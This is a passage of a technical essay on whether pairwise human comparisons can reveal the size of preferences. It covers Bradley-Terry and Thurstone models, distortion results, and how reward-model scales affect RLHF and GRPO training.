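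Asking people how strong their preference is may still not show whether the gap between two answers is large or the noise in the judgments is small. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators recorded the strength of each preference. When several annotators favoured the same answer, the stronger their preferences were, the more likely another annotator was to favour it too. Either a larger gap or less noise would produce this result, and the data couldn't distinguish the two.

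### What if everyone agrees?

Repeated comparisons can reveal the size of a gap only if noise sometimes makes the weaker side win. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives the example of a player who beats another five times out of five. The best-fitting estimate of that player's chance of winning is 100%, which both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models convert into an infinite gap, though five games are far too few to justify one.

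The problem can also affect whole groups. Bradley-Terry scores are all finite only if every possible group of items wins at least once and loses at least once against items outside the group. A single essay that wins every comparison breaks this condition, and so do ten good essays that never lose to any of the others, even if they often beat each other.

The usual remedy is to add imaginary results. In one of Glickman's methods, the analyst credits each item with a small number of extra wins, δ, and the same number of extra losses against every other item. To choose δ, the analyst can decide what a single win should mean when there is no other evidence. If one win should imply a probability q of winning again, then

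δ = (1 − q) / (2q − 1)

After five wins out of five, the estimated odds are (5 + δ) to δ. The table shows how the estimated gap depends on the analyst's choice of δ.

| What one win should imply | δ | Estimated gap after five wins out of five |
|---|---|---|
| A 75% chance of winning again | 0.5 | 2.40 |
| A 90% chance | 0.125 | 3.71 |
| A 99% chance | 0.0102 | 6.20 |

The data are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the analyst's choice of δ. Glickman suggests choosing δ by testing how well different values predict results held back from the analysis, but warns that very small or one-sided datasets may not contain enough information for this.

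When choices are nearly unanimous, the estimated gap is finite but unstable. If A wins 99 comparisons out of 100, the estimate is 4.60 in log-odds, and changing one vote lowers it to 3.89. If A wins 60, changing one vote moves the estimate by only 0.04. Comparisons are therefore least informative about the size of a difference when it is large, which is often when we most want to know it.

### How fast do the estimates improve?

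The full theorem behind the finding that comparisons and ratings improve at the same rate comes from Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. It is about minimax error, the error of the best possible method in the worst case it could face. There are d items whose true scores lie between −B and B and add up to zero. The judges' noise is σ, and n comparisons are spread evenly over all the pairs. If n is large enough, the minimax value of the average squared error per item lies between two bounds:

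c₁ × σ² × d / n ≤ error ≤ c₂ × σ² × d / n

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on B and σ, but not on the number of items or comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore roughly halves the error, and doubling the number of items roughly doubles it.

The theorem gives only bounds on the error, and they are very far apart. For Thurstone's model, Shah and colleagues gave the constants in 2014 as c₁ = 0.0008κ and c₂ = 5/κ², where κ is the chance that the best possible item beats the worst possible one, multiplied by the chance that it loses. Since κ can't exceed one quarter, the upper bound is always at least 400,000 times the lower one. The theorem therefore describes how the error changes but only loosely limits its size. In simulations with B and σ both equal to 1, the multiplier on d / n was between 0 and 9.

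If the true gaps can be arbitrarily large, the minimax error has no upper limit. This is the problem of unanimous choices again, because when a gap is very large, almost every choice is the same.

Accuracy also depends on which pairs are compared. When each item is compared only with its neighbours in a chain, small errors add up along the chain, and the worst-case error per item grows at least with the square of the number of items, instead of in proportion to it. The same is true of a ring like the one NVIDIA's engineers first used to save comparisons. By contrast, comparing every item with one common reference item is as accurate as comparing every pair, up to a constant factor.

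(The 2015 paper also prints different error rates for the seven Mechanical Turk tasks. People who scored city distances made 20% errors instead of 46%, and for taglines, scoring did slightly better than comparing. On these figures comparing won on six tasks out of seven, and its largest lead was 11 percentage points instead of 29.)

The theorem assumes that a single score for each item governs the choices, and that the analyst already knows B and σ. If those assumptions hold, enough comparisons will recover the scores, in units of noise. But the theorem does not establish whether a score in those units measures anything we care about.

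### One comparison per pair

The data for training reward models usually fall far short of what the theorem requires. Sun and colleagues contrast them with votes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), where 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times. Each model took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average, which is plenty for estimating its score. In reward modeling, each answer is typically compared only once, with one other answer, so N answers yield N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for every answer would take at least on the order of N × log N.

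With one comparison, the winner's share is always 100%. Whitfill and Slocum point out that we therefore can't tell how often the same answer would win if we asked again.

Reward models get round this by learning from similar pairs. A language model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, and the reward model learns a rule that turns those numbers into a score. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 pairs in which one answer has a spelling mistake and the other doesn't, and people prefer the clean answer in 900 of them. If the model treats these pairs as alike, it will learn to score the clean answer about 2.20 higher, even though nobody judged any pair twice.

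That figure depends on which pairs the model treats as alike. Some of the 1,000 mistakes may be harmless, while others turn the name of one drug into another. A model that groups them together will learn one gap for both kinds. Kaufmann and colleagues make the more general point that, without some other signal of strength, the usual method relies entirely on how the model generalises between comparisons.

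Sun and colleagues prove that a suitable neural network will predict the choice probabilities accurately if there are enough comparisons and the true score changes smoothly with the numbers that represent an answer. The proof assumes that those numbers contain everything that determines the score, and that the score gaps behind the choices are the ones we want.

### Strong preferences or divided judges?

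When different people make the comparisons, a 60% share for A over B has at least two explanations. Everyone may slightly prefer A, or 60% of people may strongly prefer A while the others strongly prefer B. Thurstone noticed this problem when he extended his law from one judge to many. He thought it was safe to treat a group like a single judge unless the group was "split in some curious way" over particular features of the specimens.

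A split group can even make the wrong answer win. Say 60 people out of 100 prefer A by 2.20, so each of them picks A 90% of the time. The other 40 prefer B by 4.60, so they pick A only 1% of the time. A's overall share is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 1%, or about 54%, and Bradley-Terry reports a gap of 0.18 in A's favour. But the average of the individual gaps is 0.6 × 2.20 − 0.4 × 4.60, or −0.52, which favours B. (Averaging them assumes that one unit of noise matters equally to everybody, which is doubtful in itself.)

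If each of these people makes only one choice, the data can't distinguish them from 100 people who all prefer A by 0.18. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) constructs an extreme case in which the pooled choices look exactly like indifference, although one option has the highest average value. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a proof that the average can't be recovered from one comparison per person, and examines how many repeats would be enough. Repeats help because they show that some people choose A nine times out of ten while others almost never do. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) instead estimates the average from anonymous choices and how long each one took.

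### A spelling mistake and dangerous advice

The limits so far concern how well choice shares measure a gap, but a more basic problem is what the gap means. Whitfill and Slocum describe two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the answers differ only by an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone will choose the better answer in both pairs. If it wins 99% of the time in each, Bradley-Terry gives both pairs a gap of 4.60, even though correcting the medical advice is worth far more than correcting the spelling.

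The problem is worse when the danger is hard to spot. Suppose the bad answer is fluent and well organised but recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug, and most judges don't know the right dose. The safe answer might then win only 60% of the time, a gap of 0.41. By that measure, the spelling mistake matters 11 times as much as the overdose. Adding more judges of the same kind would only make us surer of the 60%.

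The number we recover from choices measures how easily people tell two items apart, not how much the difference matters. Ease and importance may well increase together when all the differences are of one kind. In the experiment with tilted bars, the pooled choices followed the Bradley-Terry curve, with people right about 76% of the time when the gap was one step and 97% when it was three. An answer with five obvious mistakes is probably both worse and easier to reject than an answer with two. But training data mix spelling, tone, accuracy and safety, and there is no reason why a difference in tone should matter as much as a difference in safety just because each leads people to choose the better answer 75% of the time.

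### When a difference is hard to see

Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the items are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. To represent both, Xing adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

log odds of choosing A = η + β × (value of A − value of B)

Value here means how good the judge would think an answer is after considering everything relevant. The attention term β is how much of the difference in value affects the judge's choice, and it can vary from pair to pair. The default term η covers influences unrelated to value, such as the order of the answers.

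If β is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, attention only changes the unit of the scores, and Bradley-Terry works as usual. If β varies, one score per item may not be enough to fit the choices. Such scores fit only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons, since (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0 whatever the scores are.

Xing's example has three items, A, B and C, with true values 2, 1 and 0. B and C might be laid out the same way, so that C's fault stands out beside B, while A takes a different approach and is hard to compare with either. The table uses one of the sizes for which Xing checked the result.

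| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log odds | Share for the better item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair, so these preferences don't form a cycle. But the log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0 instead of zero. If we fit a Bradley-Terry model with each pair compared equally often, the scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The model ranks B first, although A is the best item and beats both the others.

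The reversal happens because B wins 64% of its comparisons overall, helped by its frequent wins over C, while A wins only 60%. When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks items by their share of wins. If A and B were compared much more often than the other pairs, A would rank first, so the ranking depends partly on which comparisons the developer collected.

The scores can still be wrong even if the choices pass the loop test. If every judge gives the same bonus to bullet points, a single score can fit the choices perfectly but will include that bonus.

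Xing also proves that neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a more flexible model can solve the problem. A 60% share could come from a gap of 0.41 and an attention of 1, or from a gap of 4.1 and an attention of 0.1, and we can learn only the product of the two from the choices. Even learning which item is better takes many more comparisons when attention is low. With a gap of 1 and full attention, we need at least 4 comparisons to get the order wrong no more than 5% of the time. If attention falls to 0.1, we need at least 325.

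To look for this kind of misfit in real data, Xing used 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 74 pairs of models. A single score left 4.2% of the variation in log odds unexplained. In simulations where a single score did govern the votes, chance alone left 2.5% unexplained on average, and 4.2% or more only about 0.8% of the time. So a single score doesn't quite fit these votes, but the misfit is small, about 0.003 bits per comparison, and some of that is sampling noise. The misfit was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06) when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

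This is weaker evidence for uneven attention than for the misfit, because pooling votes from many people with different questions could produce the same pattern, as Xing acknowledges. The test also doesn't show that any model's rank was wrong. The reversal with three items proves that such an error is possible, but nobody has yet measured how often it happens in preference data.

With the tilted bars, a single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Each bar was equally likely to be the closer one, so people were about as likely to choose the left bar when the gap was large as when it was small. The time they took to choose carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap. They averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

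## What does the missing scale do to a reward model?

Developers train chatbots to get higher scores from a reward model. They also add those scores to other scores, and sometimes release any answer that scores above a threshold. Each use depends on an assumption about what the scores mean, and comparisons support some of these assumptions much better than others.

### Three meanings of "calibrated"

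Someone who calls a reward model calibrated may mean that its scores work

- as probabilities, so that when the gap between two scores predicts that 75% of people will choose answer A, about 75% do
- as levels of quality, so that a score of 2 means an equally good answer on every prompt
- as sizes of differences, so that a gap of 2 is worth twice as much as a gap of 1, whatever the prompts are.

Scores can work perfectly as probabilities and still fail in both other ways. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to each of two prompts.

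| Answer | Score | Share of people who choose it over the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| How to clean a rug, no mistakes | 4.60 | 99% |
| The same, with an obvious spelling mistake | 0 | 1% |
| How much of a drug to take, correct dose | −3.00 | 60% |
| The same, with ten times the dose | −3.41 | 40% |

The Bradley-Terry formula turns the gaps of 4.60 for the spelling mistake and 0.41 for the overdose into these shares. But the correct drug advice has a lower score than the rug answer with the spelling mistake, so the scores don't measure how good each answer is. The gaps don't measure how serious each mistake is either, because the gap for the spelling mistake is 11 times the gap for the overdose.

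### Do predicted choices match real ones?

Researchers mostly measure calibration on predicted probabilities, which they can check with more comparisons. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It is one of several used in *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty. Researchers sort predictions into bins by probability, find the difference between the average prediction and the share that came true in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. If 600 predictions of 70% come true 70% of the time, and 400 predictions of 90% come true 80% of the time, the error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04.

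A reward model can have a low calibration error and still be useless. A model that gives every answer the same score predicts a 50% chance that the first answer in any pair is preferred. If we list the two answers in random order, the first is preferred half the time on average, so the calibration error is zero.

Mistakes can also cancel within a bin. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain in two kinds of conditions. It rains 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other, so the forecasts look right when pooled. Similarly, a reward model could predict 75% both for pairs that differ in style, where the true share is 90%, and for pairs that differ in safety, where it is 60%.

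Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, a public test in which each prompt has four candidate answers, one of them correct. They took the models on its leaderboard trained with Bradley-Terry and converted each model's four scores for a prompt into probabilities that sum to 1. The standard formula divides e^score for each answer by the sum of e^score over all four, so scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0 would give the first answer a probability of 81%. (The formula in their appendix uses the rewards themselves instead of their exponentials, which is presumably shorthand.) They then compared these probabilities with how often each answer was correct.

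Models that chose the correct answer more often also tended to be better calibrated, though some did well on one measure and less well on the other. Accuracy and calibration were most closely related on safety and on spotting off-topic answers, and least closely on mathematics and on following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies by degrees in safety, while one small slip can make a mathematical answer entirely wrong, so a model's confidence is a weaker indicator of correctness in mathematics.

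The experiment compares scores with correct answers, not with how often people choose each answer, so a model could do well on it and still predict divided opinions badly. It also converts each prompt's scores separately, so it can't show whether scores from different prompts are comparable. Thies and colleagues leave open whether better calibration leads to a better chatbot.

### What training does with a shift or a stretch

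When developers train a chatbot on these scores, they usually maximize

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and β sets how heavily the distance counts. If training works perfectly, the result for each prompt is

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

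where Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1. For any two answers, this gives

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

Adding a constant c to every score on one prompt multiplies both each answer's term and Z by exp(c / β), so the constant cancels. Comparisons therefore leave the zero point on each prompt arbitrary without harming this kind of training.

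Multiplying the scores on one prompt changes the result. Doubling them gives exp(2 × reward / β), which is the same as keeping the scores and halving β for that prompt. The chatbot then moves further from its starting point on that prompt than on others.

The table applies this to the two pairs above, with β = 1. One column starts from a chatbot that gives the better answer half the time, and the other from one that gives it 10% of the time.

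| Fault in the worse answer | Score gap | Better answer after training, from 50% | Better answer after training, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | 4.60 | 99% | 92% |
| Overdose | 0.41 | 60% | 14% |

The chatbot learns most where people agree most easily. After training, it has nearly stopped making the spelling mistake, but it still recommends the overdose 86% of the time, down from 90%.

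If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer to each prompt, training moves it 32 times as far on the spelling prompt as on the drug prompt, measured by the KL divergence in the penalty. Suppose avoiding the overdose is worth 1,000 times as much as avoiding the spelling mistake. Then training gains 0.49 × 1 + 0.10 × 1,000, or about 100. If we swapped the two reward gaps, the total distance would be the same, but the gain would be about 490.

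A weaker penalty reduces the difference. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.41 moves the chatbot from 50% to 98%. But developers can't simply remove the penalty, because it guards against flaws in the reward model.

Whitfill and Slocum prove a general version of this result. Suppose the value of a chatbot is its average reward over all prompts. Two reward functions, r₁ and r₂, then rank all possible chatbots in the same order exactly when

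r₁(prompt, answer) = a × r₂(prompt, answer) + b(prompt)

The shift b can differ from prompt to prompt, but the multiplier a must be positive and the same for every prompt. Training therefore requires rewards measured in the same unit across prompts, though their zero point can vary.

### Where else the scale matters

Choosing the best of several answers to one prompt needs neither, since only their order matters.

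A quality threshold needs scores on different questions to share the same zero. Suppose a company releases any answer that scores above 2 and sends the rest to a person. Adding 5 to every score on questions about drugs would not change any predicted choice. But in the example above, it would put the correct dose at 2.00 and the overdose at 1.59, and adding 6 would release both. The same problem affects a rule for when a chatbot should refuse to answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* advises against treating a raw reward score as an absolute value, and recommends testing a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and the behaviour of the system trained on it.

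*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to supply the missing zero by adding some absolute judgments. Its reward model assigns a probability to each rating on a fixed scale, and it learns from labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" which part of the scale an answer belongs in. Training can also include comparisons without labels. The labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on model size. On a fourth, older benchmark, accuracy fell for all four sizes. These tests mainly check the order of answers to the same prompt, so they can't show whether the labels made a threshold trustworthy.

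Rewards need a common unit before they can be meaningfully added. Suppose a developer gives equal weight to two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Answer A scores 4.60 higher than answer B on helpfulness, because almost everyone can see that it is more helpful. B scores only 0.41 higher on safety, because few people can see that it is safer. A's total is 4.19 higher, and safety would need more than 11 times the weight of helpfulness to change the result. Equal weights don't make the two qualities equally important, because each reward model's unit depends on the noise in its own set of human judgments. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper about training a model to turn music into computer programs, describes the general problem that the reward that varies most can dominate the sum, whatever weights the developer intended.

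### Dividing by the spread

Some training methods discard scale even when a developer has collected it. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method, the chatbot writes several answers to each prompt and the reward model scores them all. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each answer, which determines how strongly training pushes the chatbot towards or away from it:

advantage = (reward − average reward on this prompt) / standard deviation of rewards on this prompt

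With two answers, the advantages are always +0.71 and −0.71. If the rewards differ by d, each is d/2 away from the average, and their standard deviation is d/√2, so d cancels. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also points out that only the sign of the difference remains. With three or more answers, the advantages keep the relative spacing of the rewards within a prompt but not their scale, so rewards of 0, 1 and 5 give the same advantages as 0, 10 and 50.

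Dividing by the spread is arguably an improvement for the spelling mistake and the overdose, since both now get the same push despite their gaps of 4.60 and 0.41. But it gives every prompt an equal push whether or not the difference matters. If a developer had learned that the overdose was 1,000 times as important, the division would remove that information too.

The division also magnifies noise. Two equally good answers might score 1.00 and 1.02 by chance, and they too get advantages of ±0.71. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out the division improved the quality and variety of a chatbot's answers when the rewards came from a Bradley-Terry model. When the rewards were sparse and noise-free, the division made little difference.

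Where an answer simply passes or fails, the division changes which prompts count most. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO with large groups gives a small improvement on a prompt a weight of

1 / √(p × (1 − p))

where p is the chatbot's current chance of passing. The weight is 2 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1% or 99%. A gain of a tenth of a percentage point therefore counts five times as much on a very easy or very hard prompt as on one the chatbot passes half the time. Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, gives every such gain the same weight.

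*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a more extreme case, from training a model to recommend items. The reward for a recommendation is the share of people who named that item. If one list out of eight contains an item that 1 person in 40 named, and the other lists contain no items that anyone named, the rewards are 0.025 and seven zeros. Dividing by the spread gives that list an advantage of about 2.5, the same as if all 40 people had named the item. In one run with this kind of reward, training broke down after about 850 steps. But training worked on another model once the researchers controlled the length of the lists, and dividing by the spread helped there, so the extreme case isn't typical.

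The division can also damage calibration. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained AI forecasters with and without it, using scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. Both groups picked the right outcome about equally often, but the division made the forecasters' probabilities too extreme. The loss of scale caused this miscalibration, though it appeared in the trained model's forecasts rather than in a reward model.

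*GDPO* (2026) addresses a related problem with combining several rewards. Suppose each test is a separate reward, and the better of two answers passes one more test than the other on the first prompt and two more on the second. If we add the rewards first, the totals are 0 and 1 on the first prompt and 0 and 2 on the second, and GRPO gives advantages of ±0.71 on both. GDPO divides each reward by its own spread before adding, which gives ±0.71 on the first and ±1.41 on the second. This preserves how many rewards favour an answer but still discards the size of each reward's margin.

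It also doesn't make each reward's influence match the weight the developer gave it. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that rewards which rise and fall together reinforce each other in the sum. If "thorough", "detailed" and "safe" have equal weights, but the first two nearly always favour the same answer, together those two count almost twice as much as "safe".

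Developers can keep the scale by leaving out the division, or by dividing by one number for a whole batch of prompts, which preserves the ratios between rewards on different prompts. Either is worth doing only if the sizes of the rewards are meaningful. When the rewards come from ordinary comparisons, their scale measures how easily people agreed.

### An impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons alone can't always identify the best chatbot. They consider a single developer with preferences over whole models, so the result doesn't depend on disagreement between people. They assume that the developer can rank any two models, that these rankings never form a cycle, that they have no sudden jumps, and that mixing two models with the same third model doesn't change which of the two the developer prefers. These assumptions imply that a model's value is the sum of the values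 of its answers to all the prompts.

The developer can train only certain models, called the feasible set. One theorem covers algorithms that learn only which of two answers to the same prompt is better. It shows that no such algorithm can return the developer's favourite feasible model for every feasible set and every preference, however many comparisons it has.

The proof takes two models, the only ones available, that differ on two prompts. One gives the better answer about cleaning rugs, and the other gives the better answer about drug doses. One developer cares more about rugs and another cares more about drugs, but they agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so they supply identical comparisons. The algorithm must therefore return the same model to both developers, which is the wrong model for one of them.

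In their three-prompt example, model A's answer to the medical question is worth 100 more than model B's, and B's other two answers are each worth 0.2 more than A's. A count of wins favours B two to one, although A is better overall by 100 − 0.4 = 99.6.

The theorem rules out a guarantee but gives no estimate of how often an algorithm will choose badly. If one feasible model had the best answer to every prompt, comparisons would be enough to find it. To see whether trade-offs arise in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test examples while they trained a chatbot on comparisons by direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. The chatbot's fit to people's choices improved on average but got worse on 27% of the examples. Some of those declines may be ordinary errors on unfamiliar examples rather than trade-offs.

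The theorem would not apply to comparisons of whole models, because a developer who chose directly between A and B would reveal which prompts mattered more. But Whitfill and Slocum think it could take someone weeks to decide between two chatbots.

One objection is that the proof assumes each comparison has a fixed verdict. Real judges make mistakes, and if they make fewer when the difference is larger, the two developers in the proof would not supply identical data. Whitfill and Slocum reply that choice frequencies can badly misrepresent importance, as the spelling mistake and the medical advice show, and that real datasets rarely repeat a comparison. They add that gaps inferred from choices poorly predicted what people said they would pay for an improvement.

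Their reply doesn't refute the objection in principle, but it gives good reasons to doubt that the data developers have can reveal the sizes.

Whitfill and Slocum also tested how much sizes could help if they contained no error. They treated an existing reward model's scores as the truth and trained two copies of a small chatbot, one on which answer in each pair scored higher and the other on the size of the gap. The copy trained on sizes improved about 50% more than the other. Its advantage came mostly from pairs with large gaps, and the two did about equally well on pairs with small ones. This shows that training can make good use of sizes, but not that people can supply them, and the "true" scores came from a model that had itself learned from comparisons.

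### How much value can be lost?

Voting theorists use a measure called distortion to describe how much is lost by using rankings instead of values. It is the best achievable average value divided by the average value a method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means half the value is lost in the worst case.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that the loss can be large even when people never disagree or make mistakes and comparisons are unlimited. The paper treats a chatbot as a set of strategies learned earlier, and further training as learning which strategy to use on which question. The chatbot can't tell all questions apart, so it must sometimes use one strategy for several. The table shows a version of the paper's example, with three questions the chatbot can't tell apart.

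| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on question 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on question 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on question 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total value | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Comparisons won | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Strategy C has the highest total value, but it isn't the best on any question. A wins more comparisons, so a chatbot trained on them will learn A. Zhao and colleagues think this explains why training on human comparisons has improved reasoning less than tone or safety. A chatbot that checks its work may give a slightly worse answer to an easy question, because the checking adds clutter, and a far better answer to a hard one. The small loss and the large gain count equally in comparisons.

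For any starting model and any way of learning from comparisons, there are provably values for which the distortion is at least proportional to the square root of the number of strategies. With four times as many strategies, this lower bound doubles. The proof uses worst-case values, and real chatbots may not choose between strategies as neatly as the theory assumes, so the result doesn't estimate the typical loss.

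People do disagree, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask what follows when each person values answers differently. In their model, every value lies between 0 and 1, and each person chooses A over B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−s × (value of A − value of B)))

where s is how sharply choices follow values. (They write it as β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty in training.) If each person makes only one comparison, then no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

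(s / 2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

even with infinitely many people. To see why, take s = 5. Suppose 9% of people value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 91% value that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.04. The 9% nearly always choose their favourite, and the 91% choose against it only slightly more than half the time. The two effects balance, so every comparison between any two answers splits evenly. The favourite is worth 0.09 on average and the others about 0.036, or 2.5 times less, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from them.

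Ordinary RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, it chooses the answer with the largest share of wins. Alipour and Goyal (2026) prove in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that this rule's distortion is at most twice the minimum. Gölz and colleagues earlier showed that the distortion is at most the square of the minimum, which is a better guarantee when s is below about 4. The table uses whichever is better.

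| s | How often someone picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion no method can avoid | Most that choosing by share of wins can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

More reliable choosers make the guarantee worse, because fewer mistakes leave less information about the size of each preference.

The penalty removes that upper limit, because what RLHF learns then depends on which pairs people compared. Take s = 5 again, and suppose 97% of people value answer C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 3% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. If people compare A and B directly, A wins 71% of the time. But suppose C appears in the comparisons 200 times as often as A or B. Against C, A wins 3.2% of the time and B wins 3.6%, so B gets the higher score. If the starting model almost never writes C, the penalty keeps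 it from learning to, which leaves only A and B as options. Training then favors B, even though B is worth 0.03 on average and A is worth 0.19. Gölz and colleagues prove that losses of this kind can grow exponentially with s.

They also show that Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) avoids this. It searches for a chatbot whose answers people would, on average, choose at least as often as those of any other chatbot the penalty allows, and it does so without fitting scores. Its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum, whichever pairs people compared. In the example, it would favour A, which wins against B.

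These are worst cases, and there is little evidence about ordinary ones. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then checked the results against held-out ratings. NLHF, which served everyone from the same mix of coffees, had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-off group, meaning that group got about 78% of the value it would have had from its best mix. When the method could use information about each person's groups, the distortion fell to 1.08, or about 93% of that value. The loss for a chatbot could be considerably larger, because the stakes vary much more between a spelling mistake and an overdose than among four coffees that most people can drink.

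## Can people report the size of a preference reliably?

Training a chatbot requires rewards in the same unit on every prompt, which ordinary comparisons don't provide. Asking people how much better the preferred answer is might solve this, but the laboratory evidence isn't encouraging. In an experiment by Guest and colleagues, students were poor at judging how many sizes apart two lines were, though they had to do it from memory.

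### "Much better" or "slightly better"

In a graded choice, a person picks the better answer and says how much better it is, usually by choosing one of two or three phrases. A person's leniency still cancels out because it applies to both answers, but the phrases form a new scale, and people may differ in how readily they choose "much better".

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of how consistently people repeat such choices. In the main study, people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. The chatbot had access to personal information about them when writing one answer but not the other. They rated their preference on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten people repeated 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

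| First choice | Comparisons repeated | Same answer preferred three days later |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 46 | 34 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 29 | 17 (58.6%) |
| Both together | 75 | 51 (68.0%) |

We can roughly convert these figures into gaps between scores. If someone picks one answer with probability p each time, they make the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². This comes to 73.9% when p is about 85%, and to 58.6% when p is about 71%. Under Bradley-Terry, the gaps would be 1.70 and 0.88, so "much better" would mean about twice as large a difference as "slightly better". (The true figures may be higher, because a second verdict of "about the same" counted as a change.)

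However, the sample is too small to rely on. Even if we treat the 75 comparisons as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two percentages runs from about −7 to +37 points. The test also doesn't show whether people report the same strength twice, because it checked only which answer they preferred. Someone who changed from "much better" to "slightly better" counted as consistent. The researchers used strength to filter the choices, keeping only the 291 rated "much better" for their reward model.

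### Does strength predict what someone else will choose?

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains a much larger set of graded choices. Three to five annotators judged each of about 40,000 pairs of chatbot answers. They rated one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other, which the researchers coded as 1, 2 or 3, with a minus sign if the first answer was better. Annotators could not choose a tie.

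*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* found that stronger preferences in this dataset predict another annotator's choice. For each pair, the researchers excluded one annotator's judgment. If the remaining annotators all preferred the same answer, the researchers averaged the strength of those preferences and checked whether the excluded annotator agreed.

| Average strength of the other judgments | Judgments checked | Preferred the same answer |
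|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The way Wang and colleagues cleaned the data guarantees the two perfect scores. They kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair, and dropped the pair if even those three differed by more than 2 points. Suppose two annotators both chose +2. The third judgment can't be below 0, and 0 wasn't an option, so the third annotator must prefer the same response. A third annotator can prefer the other response only if the first two both chose "slightly better", as in +1, +1 and −1. The check would therefore have given 100% for strong preferences even if strength predicted nothing in the original judgments. Even with uncleaned data, we couldn't distinguish a larger gap from less noise.

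Wang and colleagues also found signs that groups of annotators use the phrases differently. Annotators from one company, who judged answers to general, scientific and programming questions, mostly gave overall verdicts near "better". Annotators from another, who judged answers to non-English questions, gave more verdicts near the middle. The first company may have trained its staff to give stronger judgments, or the second company's questions may have been easier, leaving smaller differences between the answers. If training is the reason, the same difference between two answers would count as 2 points from one company and 1 from the other.

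Developers can use stated strength in training by requiring a larger reward gap for a stronger preference. The researchers who ran the check added such a margin to DPO, proportional to the stated strength, which was coded 1, 2 or 3. They then used a separate reward model to compare the resulting chatbots with ones trained by ordinary DPO on the same data. On 800 prompts, the version with margins won 50.6% of the time for a model with 1 billion parameters, which is compatible with no improvement, and 54.8% for one with 8 billion.

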